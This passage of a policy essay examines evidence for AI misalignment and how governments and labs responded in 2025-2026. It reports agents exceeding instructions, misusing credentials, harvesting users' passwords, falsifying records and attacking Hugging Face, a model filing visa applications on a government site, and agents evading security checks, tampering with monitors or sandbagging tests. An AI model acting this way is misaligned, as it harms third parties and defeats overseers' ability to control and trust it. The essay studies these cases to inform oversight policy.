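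That claim was too strong even when they made it, because two months earlier Wang and colleagues had traced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o to particular features inside the model. Such diagnoses are still much less exact than NASA's, and OpenAI could only guess why one of its agents wrote the hidden-email scripts.

A fault can also persist because a company has little reason to fix it, and ChatGPT's users liked being flattered. How strongly the persistence of sycophancy suggests that developers can't fix it therefore depends on how hard they have tried. Its persistence is more informative about other faults that training rewards, because removing them means changing what the company measures. Many advocates expect dangerous misalignment to arise in this way, so sycophancy is a better comparison for it than it looks, though a poor one for ordinary bugs.

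Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect weak systems to show how strong ones will fail. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. In their view, an AI that makes clumsy mistakes is not the kind that could defeat humanity, and an AI that could defeat humanity would give no warning.

Advocates can, without contradiction, count sycophancy and other failures of weak systems as evidence of danger but not count the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety, though this may look one-sided. A weak system would almost certainly not cause a catastrophe whether or not stronger ones will, so the absence of one has a likelihood ratio near 1. But if small faults raise advocates' estimate of the danger, a steady disappearance of small faults should lower it.

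They could reply that a capable system might be hiding its faults. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, addressed this possibility in lectures in Toronto in November. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that AI systems can recognize tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. If so, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, and good behaviour in ordinary use, when the system has no reason to suspect a test, would be stronger evidence.

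### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at AISI, warned that studies of AI scheming were repeating the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to apes and reported some striking successes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. In 1979 Herbert Terrace, who had led a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed video recordings and found that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made.

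Summerfield and colleagues criticized the ape researchers for attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes and lacking a strong theory. They found the same weaknesses in much of the work on scheming, which also had too few control conditions, or comparison tests that could rule out simpler explanations. They noted that a small, close-knit group of researchers who already believed powerful AI was near wrote most of the papers, so their expectations might be shaping their interpretations.

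Later work has answered some of this criticism. Betley and colleagues used proper controls in their experiments on emergent misalignment, AISI compared several models in one exercise, and Anthropic reported how many runs it had searched. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment to be less general than it first seemed, but it didn't disappear the way Nim's sentences had. There is also less reason to suspect that researchers prompted the behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, because the agents acted against their instructions.

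Other parts of the criticism still apply. Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and an AI model labelled their motives. The outside investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which belong to the community that worried Summerfield and colleagues, although OpenAI's own report confirms most of the events. METR's catalogue of incidents includes the most interesting cheats from its own tests, much as ape researchers remembered the time Washoe signed "water bird" near a swan. Patel's story of agents founding civilizations attributes human traits at least as freely as any account of Washoe.

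### Why a disaster might teach the wrong lesson

Clear evidence of misalignment may be hard to get, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a disaster would persuade people instead. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that kills much of the population. AI companies might respond that the real danger was always AI in "the wrong hands", and that they must be allowed to rush to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this may be too cynical.

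Yudkowsky and Soares draw a parallel with COVID-19. Experts still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. The two writers think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous, but such research largely continued.

An analysis on the forum LessWrong reaches a similar conclusion after examining several possible disasters. Its criteria for a useful warning include whether people would blame AI for the event and whether they would then want less AI development or more. The table summarizes four of its cases.

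| Event | Why people might notice | Why it might not lead to limits on AI |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that AI helped someone cause | Mass illness and death | Its origin might remain disputed, and governments might want more AI for medicine |
| An AI-run attack on power, water or fuel | It disrupts daily life, as the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline did | People may get used to such attacks, and companies will offer AI as the defence |
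| Armed robots policing a crowd | Frightening pictures | People may blame the police or the robots' makers |
| A sudden improvement in drone software | Military experts would see its importance | Governments might want more of it |

Christiano thinks an AI system could deliberately add to the confusion by recruiting human allies or setting people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government then tried to shut the system down, he said, an ordinary person couldn't tell whether the AI was the problem or a government or company was abusing it.

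The reaction to the Hugging Face attack gives these fears some support. Thickstun and others pointed to the defensive uses of the same skills, and OpenAI drew a lesson about criminals, although no criminals were involved in the attack. But in September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that a shock can produce a harsh response against a target that had little to do with it. They cite the US invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, and say it happened because some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government. They conclude that people who want to halt superintelligence should prepare before any disaster.

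### Public opinion after the incidents

The Hugging Face attack was easy to blame on AI, but few people felt its effects. Before the attack, analysts at The Argument, a US magazine, discussed what might make voters care more about AI, and one worried that it would take a crisis.

Concern about AI was already high before the incidents. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in early April to pick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". In May, 71% told YouGov that AI development was moving too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow. In October, after the incidents, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% said "too fast" in an AP-NORC poll. The lower figure doesn't show that concern fell, because the May answers add up to 100%, leaving nobody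 unsure, and a poll with other answer options could easily differ by seven points.

*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that 39% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September called AI's effect on society negative. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The September poll surveyed 1,277 people, so the three-point rise could be chance. Both polls came after OpenAI's disclosure, so any real rise is more likely to reflect events in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of extinction and company leaders called for a slowdown. In the September poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% that it would be bad.

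The longest-running comparison is about extinction. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 46% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 43% that November. The wording is ambiguous because someone can be very concerned about a possibility they consider remote. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

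Politics is a likelier explanation than the incidents alone, which should have moved conservatives too, since they could follow the same news. By September Sanders was calling for a ban on superintelligence, and President Trump was rejecting the idea because he thought America should lead in AI. The gap between the parties had also appeared earlier in the year, when YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

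Other September polls show how much the wording matters. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey for Politico in which 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. To separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of the wording, researchers would need to give a random half of the participants an account of the attack and then ask everyone the same questions.

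Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said his university's poll showed that Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others". That view can be reasonable, since fraud and hacking already have victims. It also means that an AI company that blamed a disaster on people misusing its AI would be telling most of its audience something they already believed.

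## Whether attention to misuse displaces misalignment in policy

Like the American public, governments may worry more about people misusing AI than about AI systems going wrong by themselves. A ministry has limited staff, so work on fraud, hacking and weapons could leave nobody free to work on misalignment. Attention to misuse might instead help, if lawmakers who become interested in AI because of hackers then learn about misalignment. Or the two concerns might rise and fall for unrelated reasons.

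| Prediction | In laws | In institutes' mandates | In budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to misuse displaces misalignment | New laws list weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control is missing or disappears | Institutes drop research on misalignment as they take on crime and security | Money for alignment research falls as money for misuse rises |
| It brings misalignment along | Laws prompted by misuse also cover loss of control | Institutes add both kinds of work | Both rise together |
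| It has no effect | Clauses on loss of control come and go for other reasons | Changes follow elections, or incidents involving misalignment | The two amounts are unrelated |

Displacement can also mean either that misalignment gets a smaller share of resources or that less research is done on it. If an institute's budget grows from £10 million to £30 million and its spending on misalignment grows from £4 million to £6 million, misalignment's share halves, but the institute spends 50% more on it. The smaller share may mean that misalignment gets less of the director's time, even as research on it grows.

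### Experiments on public concern

The best experiments on whether concern about one AI risk reduces concern about another tested the opposite complaint, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

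Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

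The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. "Not significant" means the result could easily be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | Scale | First measured | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
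| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Only the −0.42 result supports the complaint about distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June study. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

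Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about current harms, not whether news of current harms reduces concern about misalignment. The answer to the second question could differ. Most people already have a settled worry about misinformation or losing their jobs, and five headlines may be too few to weaken it. Worry about machines escaping control is newer and vaguer, so it may be easier to displace.

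The experiments included a group that read only about immediate harms and then rated existential ones. The article's statistical tests concern the extinction headlines, but the data are public, so someone could test whether reading about immediate harms affects how people rate existential ones. That would still be only a partial test, because the headlines were about AI's effects on society, not about spies or criminals using it to break into companies.

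### Attitudes and agendas

A survey of people's worries also doesn't show how institutions choose between dangers. A person can worry about two dangers without giving anything up, but an institute with one vacancy has to choose between a specialist in pathogens and a specialist in alignment. Attitudes don't reliably turn into policy either. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Congress had still not passed a general law on the most advanced models.

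Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, look at institutions instead. They split the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies direct public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these four effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

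Swoboda and colleagues find most of the argument unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings about existential risk. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the argument predicts. They also doubt that attention is a fixed quantity, since rules made for one kind of risk may help with another. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, regulators could make developers remove biased text from training data, which might do nothing about existential risk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, so the paper probably leans toward taking them seriously. Its three questions are still useful, and they apply equally well to the claim that attention to misuse distracts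 from misalignment.

### The British and American institutes

Britain is the obvious place to look for displacement. According to Meyer (2025), the government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over a superintelligent system, with some attention to misinformation and bias. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

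Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also announced a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Near the end, he added that in the future, risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people.

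The UK AI Security Institute kept its Control and Alignment teams to work on loss of control, though the letter alone suggested that research on misalignment would shrink. Another team studies safeguards against misuse. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund started with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. It grew to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its first round paid for over 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

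The shift towards misuse happened, but spending on alignment research did not fall. The fund is weaker evidence of the government's own priorities than its size suggests, because companies and other governments supplied part of the money. The best test of displacement would be how the institute divides its staff and computing power between misuse and misalignment, which can't be determined from the fund.

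In 2025, Kyle's letter ruled out work by the institute on bias and freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, among those who objected. People who worry about misalignment and people who worry about bias often regard each other as rivals for attention, yet both had reason to be nervous about this change. In Britain, the shift toward crime and national security displaced work on unfairness in present-day systems, but not work on misalignment.

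The American institute fits the displacement prediction better. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined the models that most needed oversight to include those that could evade human control through deception or obfuscation. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the US Department of Commerce told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control was not among the examples, and such a rule disadvantages risks that nobody has yet demonstrated.

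It is doubtful that attention to misuse caused this. The new administration disliked the word "safety" and much of what its predecessor had done under that name, and would probably have rewritten the mandate even without any criminal misuse of chatbots. A month later, its AI Action Plan called for research on how to interpret and control AI systems. The institute also had more basic problems. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick in August 2026 that CAISI had no permanent leadership, and that Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, had lost the top job four days after starting it. These problems may lead the institute to neglect misalignment even if no one has decided that misuse matters more.

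### Which laws name loss of control

Laws on advanced AI offer little evidence that attention to misuse displaces misalignment. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model could do so by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The plans must also cover models used inside the company, including the risk that they get around oversight.

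Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behavior don't count.

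The deception clause is only about misalignment, and it is the only one of the four that can apply before anyone is harmed, though its standard is still demanding. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only this clause could have covered it. The agents falsified records, and the exception for tests might not apply because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But a company's lawyer could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not their developer.

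New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, began with wider wording. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if it was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The July attack would have fitted that description much more easily. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that largely adopted California's definitions, to give companies one standard. This narrowed the act's provisions on misalignment without anyone having to argue that fraud or hacking was more urgent.

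The European Union is the most explicit about misalignment. Its AI Act of 2024 mentions both deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception, resistance to having goals changed and power-seeking among the possible sources. Signatories must examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

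All three texts already covered loss of control before the first large espionage campaign run mostly by AI became public in November 2025. The wave of AI-run attacks therefore can't be why they cover it, and the attacks didn't displace it either. The texts do show one way attention to misuse could bring misalignment into policy. They define their subject by the size of the harm, which puts weapons, hacking and runaway systems on one list, so a lawmaker who votes for the list because of bioweapons also votes for the rest. But a law can list loss of control without there being inspectors who know what to look for.

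### Policy before and after July 2026

The US federal government had begun to act on AI before the Hugging Face attack, mostly framing it as a matter of national security. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order allowing officials to assess the security risks of the most advanced systems before release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. The same month, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk included harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The draft would also give CAISI $300 million over three years, but the reported figure has no breakdown of how the institute would divide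 the money.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Five measures followed within three months.

| Measure | What it covers | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan and others) | Severe risks from the most advanced models, with safety plans, incident reports and outside audits | Introduced 23 July; waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | Loss of control, with power to order a shutdown | Introduced 23 July; no floor vote by mid-September |
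| US–China dialogue | A channel for AI incidents, and talks | Announced 25 September; next exchange due by November |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies' internal controls, outside auditors and board committees | Signed 29 September; voluntary |
| Guidance on control incidents | Uninstructed actions by AI agents | Published 16 October; voluntary |

The June draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the size of the developer. Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a commentary, presents the bill as an answer to an attack that officials were treating as "a giant oopsie". But the bill's sponsors had included autonomous harm in their draft seven weeks before the attack was disclosed,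 so it can't have given them the idea, though it may have helped them get attention.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the progress of Obernolte's package as of mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the parts of the package could be combined for a House vote in December. Eleven other bills from the package had cleared a committee, but none had reached the floor. For three years, the package would also block state laws on how companies develop models, and Trahan's office said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. Advocates would then lose California's clause on deception unless the federal text had an equivalent. That possible loss is a more concrete threat to misalignment policy than anything that has come from attention to fraud.

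The AI Kill Switch Act goes further than any of the state laws. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), it would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that would allow such an order. They resemble the behaviors studied in misalignment research: a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring, pursues a goal its developer never intended, changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights. Unintended conduct by an AI that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify.

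Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its many definitions would have been hard to write in that time, so they had probably been working on it already. The bill also might not have covered the research model behind most of the July attack. By Anadolu's account, it would apply to companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and OpenAI did not plan to release that model.

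Opponents questioned whether the attack involved a loss of control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it", and had found security flaws along the way. He also warned that companies would do the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. His description of the attack omits that the agents' instructions ruled out the route they took. But if most members of Congress accepted that description, they could treat the attack as a matter for existing cybersecurity law and see no need for a law on misalignment, even though they are unlikely to get a better example of the problem.

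The accord and the dialogue with China are less specific about either danger. An outside auditor or a channel for reporting incidents could be used for a hacker's misuse of a model or for a model acting alone. Their names are also political. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that Trump's administration now requires officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government's statement on the dialogue kept to "AI".

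The October guidance is the clearest change. CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, wrote it with the NSA and CISA. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance also defines a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and its examples include unauthorized payments and unauthorized movement of physical machinery. Sixteen months earlier, Lutnick's examples of what the same institute should study were all things people might do with AI.

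This sequence is hard to reconcile with displacement, because federal attention to loss of control grew even as reports of misuse increased. An attack by uninstructed agents, which came in between, explains that attention better than the misuse reports do. The American record best fits the prediction that misuse has no effect, but it covers only one country over eighteen months, and the guidance is not binding.

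### What security officials respond to

Some people who want governments to act on misalignment expect security officials to respond to weapons and hacking instead. If a company reports that a model copied its own weights to another server, an official may see an odd fault that the company caught and fixed. The danger lies in what the copies might do later, and seeing it requires an argument the official may never have heard. Officials need no such argument to see the danger when a model designs a new pathogen or finds a software flaw that impresses an intelligence agency. On this view, these dangers may well shock governments into action, but the measures they take may do little about misalignment.

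However, officials do respond to signs they have been told in advance to look for. If an intelligence briefing named three warning signs in the spring and two of them appeared in the autumn, a second briefing reporting them would get attention even if the signs looked dull. Legal definitions can have the same effect. A state official who receives a report of a model deceiving its developer doesn't need a theory of misalignment to know that it matters, because the law already identifies such deception as important.

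*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), makes a similar claim about policymakers in general, that they are increasingly aware of misuse and "less aware of misalignment". Its author, Carter Musheno, was an intern there. He offers no survey or count of hearings, and the claim seems to rest on his impression. He plausibly attributes the problem to people using "misalignment" for everything from a chatbot's mistake to a hidden plan, so that officials can't tell which cases deserve alarm. He recommends common templates for classifying and reporting misaligned behavior.

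The claim fits the mandates of 2025 better than it fits Congress in the summer of 2026. Judging by their list, Lieu and Moran almost certainly knew about misalignment. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's audience of broadband companies that his priority was catastrophic risk, including systems that pursue aims their operators did not intend. But these members are unusually interested in the subject. By Liccardo's account, their colleagues had not yet brought any serious AI bill to the floor, which suggests that ignorance of misalignment was not the main obstacle to legislation.

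The events of July 2026 don't settle whether security officials would act on misalignment alone, because the agents' misconduct was a hack, which would also have alarmed officials who cared only about intrusions. The visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a live government website are a better test. They involved no break-in, weapon or criminal, and the White House still demanded immediate disclosure of such incidents. But the website belonged to the State Department, and the response might have been slower if it had belonged to a private company.

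## Which misuse and accident safeguards also help against misalignment

Protection against criminals may also provide some protection against misaligned AI systems. But most security measures are designed to stop outsiders, who first need a password, a way into the network, or an account. A misaligned system usually already has access, which its developer gave it for legitimate work.

Two months before they attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents misused access the company had given them. They had a shared credential for downloading software packages from an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used it to build their first message board and didn't need to exploit any flaw. The credential gave them access to the service, but they didn't have permission to use it that way. Similarly, Eurasia Review notes that a company may want a purchasing agent to compare offers but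 not to place an order.

| Safeguard | Threat it was built for | What carries over to misalignment | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity checks | Criminals who open accounts | Checks at other companies make it harder for an agent to get money, accounts or computers | The developer's own agents are not customers |
| Refusal training and misuse filters | Users who ask for harmful help | A filter can block a dangerous action whoever thought of it | Refusals depend on the model under suspicion, and filters miss harm that looks like ordinary work |
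| Protection of model weights | Thieves and spies | Limits on outgoing data also hinder a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere | A system can misbehave on its developer's own computers |
| Activity monitoring | Intruders and suspicious customers | Most of it, if it covers the developer's own agents | An agent may know about the monitor and alter the records |
| Capability thresholds | Models that could help people make weapons or attack networks | A test for a dangerous skill is relevant whoever would use the skill | The test doesn't show what a model tends to do |
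| Incident reporting | Break-ins and stolen data | Victims and other companies learn of the danger | A report on the damage leaves out why the agent acted |
| Outside audits | Companies that neglect their own rules | Auditors can check containment and monitoring | Finding out what a model is aiming at takes access to the model and its training |
| Liability | Companies that neglect safety | A reason to contain any system that might do harm | It comes too late for irreversible harm and can discourage candor |

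### Identity checks, refusals and filters

Customer identity checks are the measure most specific to misuse. The advocacy newsletter secureainow, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, points out that companies use their most capable models internally first, often for months before release. Identity checks don't apply during that time because there are no customers.

Checks at other companies can at least slow an agent down. Claude Mythos 5 had to find an email provider that didn't ask for a phone number before it could publish its package on PyPI. At Hugging Face, however, the agents could pass for real users without accounts of their own, because on 10 July one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

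Developers can also apply identity checks to the agents themselves. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that many of the companies and researchers who wrote to NIST about securing agents wanted every agent to have its own credentials, with narrow permissions that a company could cancel immediately. Ericsson described agents as "new insiders". If each of OpenAI's agents had used its own credential, staff could more easily have seen which ones were leaving notes and cut them off.

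Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and it might also lead a model to drop a harmful plan of its own. But it relies on the judgment of the same model whose alignment is in doubt. Many commenters to NIST did not trust it even against outsiders, because attackers who adapt their methods had got past such defenses more than 90% of the time. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one control outside the model that always applies the same rule. For example, a block on payments over £100 works the same whether a criminal tricked the agent into paying or the agent chose to pay.

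OpenAI says the filters in its products would have flagged the July agents' work as unsafe. But the whole test was about hacking, so the filters would also have flagged the parts OpenAI had asked for. Such filters recognize dangerous subjects but don't check whether an agent has left its task. A hacking filter would not have caught the Anthropic model that filed visa applications on a live government website, or the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails.

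### Weights, monitoring and thresholds

Limits on outgoing data help against both model theft and a model's attempts to escape, because either requires getting the weights out of the developer's network. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to pay particular attention to ways of copying weights or running a model where nobody monitors it. Protecting weights also protects whatever good behavior the developer has trained into the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a thief with the weights is effectively in the designers' position and can retrain the model to serve other aims.

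Protecting the model weights does little against the "rogue deployment" that METR worries about, which would run on the developer's own machines. Some agents may also need access to the weights for their work, as some engineers do.

Of the safeguards against misuse and accidents, monitoring helps most against misalignment, provided that developers use it on their own systems. OpenAI had been monitoring its models' written reasoning mainly during internal programming work, not during research runs like the July test. It now aims to monitor every model connected to tools, and says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have helped only if someone had acted on the alert, and on 27 June staff had decided that an earlier alert didn't require them to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if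 they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that conventional tools for monitoring networks and user accounts may not detect unauthorized actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They added that cutting off one computer may not contain an agent connected to many services.

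An agent inside the company may also be able to tamper with the monitoring, something a dishonest customer can rarely do. In October METR argued that, as AI systems start covering up their misbehavior, developers should protect the tools that record it, treating them as critical security infrastructure. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because researchers have too much data to read. The October guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone.

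A capability threshold is a commitment to add safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out an advanced cyberattack. The test measures whether the model is capable of the act, which matters for both misuse and misalignment, but it provides no evidence about whether the model would attempt it. A misaligned model might also deliberately do badly on the test. OpenAI has now promised thresholds based on behavior. If a model misbehaves badly enough during reinforcement learning, the company will contain it at once, correct it during training or fix the problem before the next run. OpenAI's plan lists these responses but not the levels of misbehavior that would trigger them.

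### OpenAI's test of its product safeguards

After the attack, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards in its products would have changed how its models behaved. It measured how often models working on ExploitGym tasks tried to compromise infrastructure outside the task. Some models had the short, generic instructions OpenAI uses to evaluate research models, and others had a product's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the set-up of either ChatGPT or Codex, its programming agent. Codex's instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

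If this result holds, it is good news for OpenAI's customers and supports the skeptics' view that the July attack depended heavily on missing precautions. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself, calls them preliminary and reports only the ratios, not the number of runs or the original rate. "Can fall" also doesn't specify how often the rate fell that far.

The original rate matters because there are many agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of runs included an attempt before and 0.05% did afterwards. Over 40,000 runs, attempts would fall from 2,000 to 20. Twenty might be harmless if each agent worked alone, but in July a single agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others.

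OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the test can't show which mattered more. If the instructions did, the model may still have the tendency, just as GPT-4o may have kept its tendency to flatter after an edited prompt reduced its flattery. The tendency could return when someone uses the model with different instructions. Researchers will keep using different instructions, because they can't measure a model's full hacking ability with the safeguards on.

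The result is even harder to apply to future models, because a model with a hidden aim would also behave well inside a closely watched product if it expected to be caught. But it is evidence against the simpler fear that models will attack whenever they have the skill.

OpenAI also had a second model review records of the July attack, as one can in Codex for actions that need special permission. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. But the agents had acted without a reviewer to stop them, so the records can't show how they would have responded to being blocked. They might have given up, or they might have looked for a way around the reviewer, since they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks.

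### The October 2026 practices on control incidents

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their October guidance for control incidents, which are uninstructed actions that ordinary security procedures handle badly. An agent's action can count as a control incident even if the developer never wrote down the limit it breaches, such as not emailing strangers, and even if the action affects no one outside the company.

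The ten practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA particularly meant them for unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. Companies that deploy such agents may also apply the practices. In May, CISA (2026) had published separate advice for organizations adopting agents more generally, jointly with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

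The October practices are voluntary, and so is telling NIST and the NSA about a control incident or near miss. A company must still meet any legal duty to report a cyberattack to CISA, so the law may require it to report the break-in but not why the agent did it. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies didn't have to report such events.

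Much of the guidance is standard security work, such as limiting access, rehearsing for emergencies and keeping logs. Other parts make sense only if the AI system itself may be the problem. Going by the summary in National Law Review, they include the following:

- Developers should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their set-up frequently.
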